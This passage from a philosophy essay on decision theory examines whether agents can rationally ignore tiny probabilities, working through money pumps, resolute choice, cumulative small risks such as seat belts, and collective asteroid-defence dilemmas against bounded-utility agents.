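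The exploiter knows nothing that the agent doesn't. This matters because losing to someone with more information is no sign of irrationality, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. They discuss agents with cyclic preferences, which Cibinel thinks some threshold rules lead to, and they answer the objection to backward induction that an agent has no reason to trust its own future rationality at a point it could reach only by choosing irrationally. In their money pump, every move that backward induction recommends ends the agent's choices, so the argument doesn't need that trust. The argument here doesn't need it either. If refusing were rational, the agent could trust itself to respond rationally to the second offer by making the exchange, but that makes refusing worse than paying.

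### The Continuity money pump

Suppose the agent now has 900 doses and a ticket with a one in a million chance of saving a billion people, except that the ticket has a one in a billion chance of being void. Its overall chance of winning is just below one in a million, so the agent considers it worthless. An exploiter offers to replace it with one that is certainly valid, in exchange for all 900 doses. The new ticket's chance of winning is exactly one in a million, which the agent counts, so the agent values it at 1,000 lives and accepts. The trade raises the probability of winning by 10⁻¹⁵, which is worth a millionth of a life in expectation.

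These preferences violate Continuity. The valid ticket is better than saving 900 lives for certain, which is better than nothing, but adding any chance of nothing to the ticket makes it worse than saving the 900.

An agent could instead ignore probabilities of one in a million or less and count all higher ones. This avoids the violation, because any probability that counts can fall slightly and still count. Kosonen shows that this rule violates a related axiom, Mixture Continuity, and that the exploiter only needs to choose a probability slightly above the threshold. In this example, a valid ticket with a chance of 1.0000000005 in a million would be enough.

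She includes tail discounting among the rules that violate Continuity in these ways. But with Beckstead and Thomas's weights, tail discounting largely avoids the version of the pump that causes large losses. The weight of a prize rises smoothly from zero at the threshold, so the agent gives up almost no more for a slight increase in probability than the increase adds to the expected number of lives saved.

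A third version of the pump does work against tail discounting, and against other rules that use improbable outcomes to break ties. Suppose a prospect has a 10% chance of saving 100 people and a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of saving a million. The agent slightly prefers it to a copy that would save only 999,000 in the improbable case. But if the original has even a one in a googol chance of being void, its 10% chance falls slightly and the agent prefers the copy. It gives up 1,000 lives in the improbable case to avoid a practically zero risk. The exploiter will probably gain nothing, but his expected gain is positive.

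Kosonen worries less about the Continuity pumps than about the Independence pump, because the agent at least gets a slightly higher probability for its payment. She adds that an expected utility maximiser with unbounded utility also accepts gambles that are arbitrarily close to a sure loss, as in Pascal's mugging. But it won't pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the probability of a given prize.

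### Different ways of planning

The agent might avoid the Independence pump by changing how it plans. Under myopic choice, it takes whatever looks best now and ignores what it will do later. So it values its ticket and doses at 25 lives, refuses to pay, and makes the exchange if the event happens.

But the exploiter can reverse the order. Suppose the agent starts with ten doses and a 0.75 in a million chance of saving 30 million people, which it ignores because the probability is so small. The exploiter offers a 1.5 in a million chance of saving ten million people in exchange for both. The myopic agent accepts, since it expects to save 15 people with the new chance and only ten with the doses. If the agent wins, the exploiter offers to swap the ten million sure lives for an even chance of saving 30 million, and the agent accepts again. Over the two trades, the agent has given up its ten doses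 for the same 0.75 in a million chance it started with. An agent using backward induction would avoid this trap but fall into the original one.

A resolute agent makes a plan and keeps to it unless something unexpected happens. In the original pump, it plans to refuse both offers, and it keeps the ten million sure lives if the event happens. This works, and Kosonen accepts that someone might reasonably make that choice.

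Her objection uses a ticket that saves one life unless a one in a million event happens. If the event happens, there is a 99.9% chance that 10¹⁰⁰ people die and a 0.1% chance that the ticket still saves one life. Before the outcome is settled, the exploiter will offer to cancel the ticket, so that nobody dies and nobody is saved. At the start, the deaths have a probability of only 0.999 in a million, which the agent ignores, so it treats a plan to keep the ticket as certain to save one life. Planning to cancel after the event would lower the chance of saving that life to 0.999999. The agent will therefore pay up to a millionth of the value of a life to prevent the later offer. To avoid paying, a resolute agent must plan to refuse the offer and, if the event happens, accept a 99.9% chance of 10¹⁰⁰ deaths when it could have cancelled the ticket.

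Kosonen thinks this act is unreasonable even as part of a plan, though a defender can say that resolute choice is supposed to recommend acts that would look unreasonable outside the plan. She adds that an agent that isn't resolute would still commit to the act at the start if it could. Before making the later choice, it would also prefer not to find out whether the event had happened, even though the information is free. She anticipates the reply that calling this irrational just restates the objection to the agent's original preference, but she finds that preference hard to accept even if nobody exploits it.

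The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed self-regulation for cyclic preferences. Under this rule, an agent avoids any option that could lead to an outcome it wouldn't choose from all those now available. Kosonen adapts the rule to cases involving chance by applying it to plans. In the original pump, the only plan the agent would choose at the start is to refuse both offers. But the agent knows it will make the exchange, so paying leads to one plan it wouldn't choose and refusing to pay leads to another. Self-regulation can't rule out both options, so it gives no guidance.

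Kosonen also tries two narrower policies. The first forbids paying for a plan that the agent could keep for free. It stops the agent from paying in the original pump, but not in a three-way version. There, the agent starts with ten doses and the 0.75 in a million chance of 30 million. It can buy the 1.5 in a million chance of ten million for five doses, followed by an offer to exchange it, or for ten doses with no later offer. The policy forbids the five-dose deal because the agent would end up with its original chance and five fewer doses, so the agent pays all ten doses instead.

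The second policy handles this case by forbidding the agent to give up more than it has to for any plan. But in the original pump, the exploiter can get around the policy by asking for the ten doses and also swapping the ticket for one with a very slightly lower chance of winning. The agent then ends up with a different plan, so the policy permits the trade. Kosonen also finds it arbitrary to forbid these plans but permit others that the agent considers even worse.

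She concludes that the Independence pump makes ignoring small probabilities much less plausible. A defender could reply that refusing both offers was never really available, given what the agent would do after the event. She answers that the argument is against the agent's preferences, and an agent with different preferences could have kept the doses. This is a good answer if the agent must use backward induction. For a defender who accepts resolute choice, the serious problem is the terrible ticket, which involves no exploitation.

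### Can the agent spot the exploiter?

A defender might reply that such exploiters are rare. In the first pump, the exploiter needs an event with a probability of at least one in a million but less than two in a million, a prize of millions of lives, and some knowledge of the agent's threshold. An agent that forecasts well could avoid most such situations, and its losses in the rest might be small compared with its other gains.

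This is a fair point about how much the agent is likely to lose to traders. But recognising the exploiter doesn't help by itself, since the agent in the example already knows the trader's whole plan and pays anyway. The same sequence of choices can also arise without a trader. For example, a relief agency might be preparing for a disaster with a probability of 1.5 in a million. After the disaster, it would choose a risky rescue that might save 30 million people over a safe one that saves 10 million. If it followed the threshold agent's rule, it would give up ten lives now to commit itself to the safe rescue.

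In the discussion of *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Sotala suggested building a system that detects circular trades and similar exploits as they happen and then makes local adjustments, rather than trying to make preferences perfectly coherent. He pointed out that people probably don't have coherent preferences and still seem to do fine.

This could limit the damage from an exploiter who keeps repeating a trick. But in the Independence pump the agent pays at the first step, so there is no cycle of trades to detect. To recognise the loss, the system would have to compare what the agent did with the plan it rejected. It would then have to decide which preference to change. It could make the agent keep the ten million sure lives, which is resolute choice in a single case, or make it count the 0.75 in a million chance. If it always chose the second repair, the agent would gradually lose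 its threshold and, with unbounded utility, start accepting the long shots the threshold was meant to rule out.

### Small risks that add up

A reader of *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* imagined that an unhealthy diet raises the risk of each of a million diseases by one in a million. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting at least one disease is about 63%. Someone who ignores such small risks would eat badly if they considered the diseases one by one, but not if they considered the chance of getting any disease at all. The reader found it strange that the choice should depend on how we categorize diseases.

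The threshold agent would count each disease if its probability were exactly one in a million, but would ignore it at 0.9 in a million, even though the total risk would still be about 59%. If the diet is a single lifelong choice, Stochastic Discounting and tail discounting can take this risk into account, because they use the probability of an outcome at least as bad as the mildest disease. They work less well if each of a million meals adds the risk of one disease and the agent judges each meal only by the harm it might do on its own.

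Seat belts raise the same problem. If a driver has a one in a million chance of dying on a 500-mile journey, the chance on a ten-mile trip is one in 50 million. Over two such trips a day for 50 years, the risk adds up to about one in 1,370. An agent that considers each trip separately and ignores risks below one in a million would never wear a seat belt.

The result is different if the agent considers its whole situation. Another reader put the chance of dying in the next 24 hours at about 30 in a million. If the agent treats all deaths that day as similar outcomes, their combined probability is above its threshold, so it counts even an increase from 30 to 30.02 in a million. But other chances can then make a long shot count too. For example, a chance of heaven can make the agent count the payoff promised by Pascal's mugger. The agent can prevent this by measuring only the gains and losses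 from the present choice, but then the driver ignores the seat belt.

The reader who imagined the million diseases also joked about making a killing from an "inverse lottery" if people ignored small probabilities. It has 10,000 tickets, and each holder receives $1, except one who must pay $20,000. The holders' average result is

(9,999 × $1 − $20,000) / 10,000 = −$1.0001,

so the organiser makes $10,001. Someone using Buffon's limit of one in 10,000 would ignore the penalty and take a ticket. The threshold agent would decline, but the organiser could issue two million tickets with a penalty of $4 million. The chance of having to pay is then 0.5 in a million, and the average loss is still just over $1. An agent that considers its tickets together would stop after one, because a second would raise the chance to one in a million. But if two million such agents take one ticket each, they lose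 $2,000,001 between them.

### Whole policies instead of single choices

The obvious remedy is to apply the threshold to policies rather than to single choices. Kosonen reports that Monton and Smith both recommend evaluating relevantly similar choices together, in reply to an earlier objection by Yoaav Isaacs. The driver then compares a lifetime with a belt to a lifetime without one. A lifetime risk of one in 1,370 is far above the threshold of one in a million, so the driver wears the belt. The same reasoning resolves the case of the million meals.

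One of Sotala's readers defended this approach by saying that a policy of heeding small risks will probably leave you better off, while a policy of paying muggers never will. This reader would choose the threshold that gives the best median outcome over a lifetime. But wearing a seat belt doesn't improve the median outcome by itself, because with a one in 1,370 risk the median driver never has a fatal crash. The policy will probably make a difference only if it also covers many other dangers, such as fires and illnesses. So the agent has to decide which dangers to group together, and grouping only those with exactly the same probability would make little sense.

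Using lifetimes also makes rational choice depend on how long the agent expects to live. One reader asked whether a thousand years spent frozen would count. Sotala replied that length of life already affects which deals are sensible. He would now refuse a deal with a 99% chance of instant death and a 1% chance of 20 extra healthy years, but would accept it on his deathbed. Expected utility theory can explain this too, because he has less to lose on his deathbed. Under Sotala's rule, however, life expectancy also decides whether a probability counts at all. With his original limit of one expected occurrence, a person who will live 80 years should ignore a disaster that happens every 80.01 years, but might organise their whole life around one that happens every 79.99 years. Another reader noted that if the disaster were bad enough, phasing the risk in gradually would only move the jump, perhaps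 to once in 8,000 years.

Kosonen points out that judging choices together doesn't prevent the money pumps either. The Independence pump works in a single run, so there are no similar choices to judge alongside it. The agent could treat its two responses to the exploiter as a single policy, but that would again be resolute choice.

### When each contribution is negligible

Small probabilities that different people face separately can also combine into a large one. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Each system has a tiny chance of success and a small downside. Suppose there are ten million systems, each with an independent 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of stopping the asteroid, and that firing one kills one person. If every operator fires, the chance of at least one success is about 99.3%. But if each operator follows a rule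 that ignores improbable states, they ignore the state in which their own system makes the difference, so nobody fires and eight billion people die.

Derek Parfit called cases like this Each-We Dilemmas, where if each person does better by a theory's standards, the group does worse. People often answer such problems, as they do with voting, by saying that a tiny chance of making a difference can justify an act if the stakes are high enough. Someone who ignores tiny chances can't give that answer.

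The threshold agent ignores improbable outcomes instead of improbable states, so its choice depends on what it expects the others to do. If everyone else fires, the Earth is already likely to survive, and the agent counts the small increase in the chance of survival from its own system, worth about 27 lives. If nobody else fires, its system gives the Earth a 0.5 in a million chance of survival, which the agent ignores. Such agents might therefore all fire or all hold back.

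Kosonen gives a second example of how rules of this kind work. Many asteroids each have a tiny chance of hitting the Earth, and each defence system can target only one. Under such a rule, an operator who considers only their own asteroid ignores it, although the chance that at least one asteroid will hit is high.

Kosonen argues that people who ignore small probabilities can avoid these dilemmas only if they ask whether everyone together has a non-negligible chance of making a difference, a requirement she calls Collective Difference-Making. They could do this by setting the threshold for ignoring probabilities low enough or by evaluating everyone's choices as a whole. They can still ignore Pascal's mugger when many people face the same one, because their chances aren't independent. Either he has the powers he claims or he doesn't, so a googolplex of victims are no more likely than one to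 see him keep his word.

Several considerations could support this reasoning. A group might have a reason to act that gives each member a reason to contribute, or the consequences might be best if everyone accepted a rule of firing. Under evidential decision theory, agents treat their choices as evidence about what will happen, so an operator's decision to fire could be evidence that similar operators will fire. Kosonen notes that this last reason applies only if the operators are similar enough.

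It is also hard to say who belongs to the group. If operators count only people on their own planet, the dilemma can return between planets. Each planet might have one system with a tiny chance of stopping its own asteroid. Every operator would then hold back, although at least one planet would probably have survived if all had fired. If operators count everyone everywhere, they may never ignore a small probability, and what they should do depends on choices in distant galaxies. They would also need to estimate how many others face similar choices. If there is only a tiny chance that countless others do, an agent will conclude that it was right whether it ignores that chance or counts it.

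### What the bounded agent avoids

The bounded agent refuses to pay in the Independence pump. It would accept the exchange after the event, because an even chance of saving 30 million lives has a utility of about 14.6 million, compared with 9.9 million for saving ten million for sure. At the start, refusing and then exchanging is worth about 31.8, and paying is worth about 14.9. Independence guarantees that the agent's best plan at the start is still its best plan after the event, so the agent needs no special policy to keep to it and never pays to avoid free information.

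In the Continuity pump, the agent would give up only about half a millionth of a life for the ticket that is certain to be valid, because the extra probability is worth no more than that to it. It would also cancel the ticket that might kill 10¹⁰⁰ people if it assigns a low enough utility to that many deaths.

Small risks always count for the bounded agent, so a one in 50 million chance of death is at least a weak reason to wear a seat belt on every trip. If its formula applies to dollars, the agent declines both versions of the inverse lottery. It also fires at the asteroid even if nobody else does, because a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of saving eight billion people is worth about 444 units and firing gives up only one.

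An expected utility maximiser with u(n) = n avoids these losses too, since it also satisfies Independence. But Kosonen points out that agents with unbounded utility are vulnerable to other money pumps, because they violate versions of Independence that cover infinitely many outcomes. Agents with bounded utility avoid those money pumps as well.

However, satisfying Independence doesn't protect a group of bounded agents from every Each-We Dilemma. Suppose ten billion of them can each save one life for certain or take an independent 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10²⁰. If each agent applies its formula only to the lives it saves itself, the chance is below its cut-off of about 10⁻⁹, so they all take the sure life and save ten billion people. If they had all gambled, they would have had a 99.3% chance of saving at least 10²⁰. The same formula gives the gambles an expected utility of about 993 million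 and the sure lives about 909 million when it is applied to the group's total. An agent that applied it to the total would gamble if it expected the others to take the sure lives, because one more life adds less than a hundredth of a unit of utility when ten billion people are already safe.
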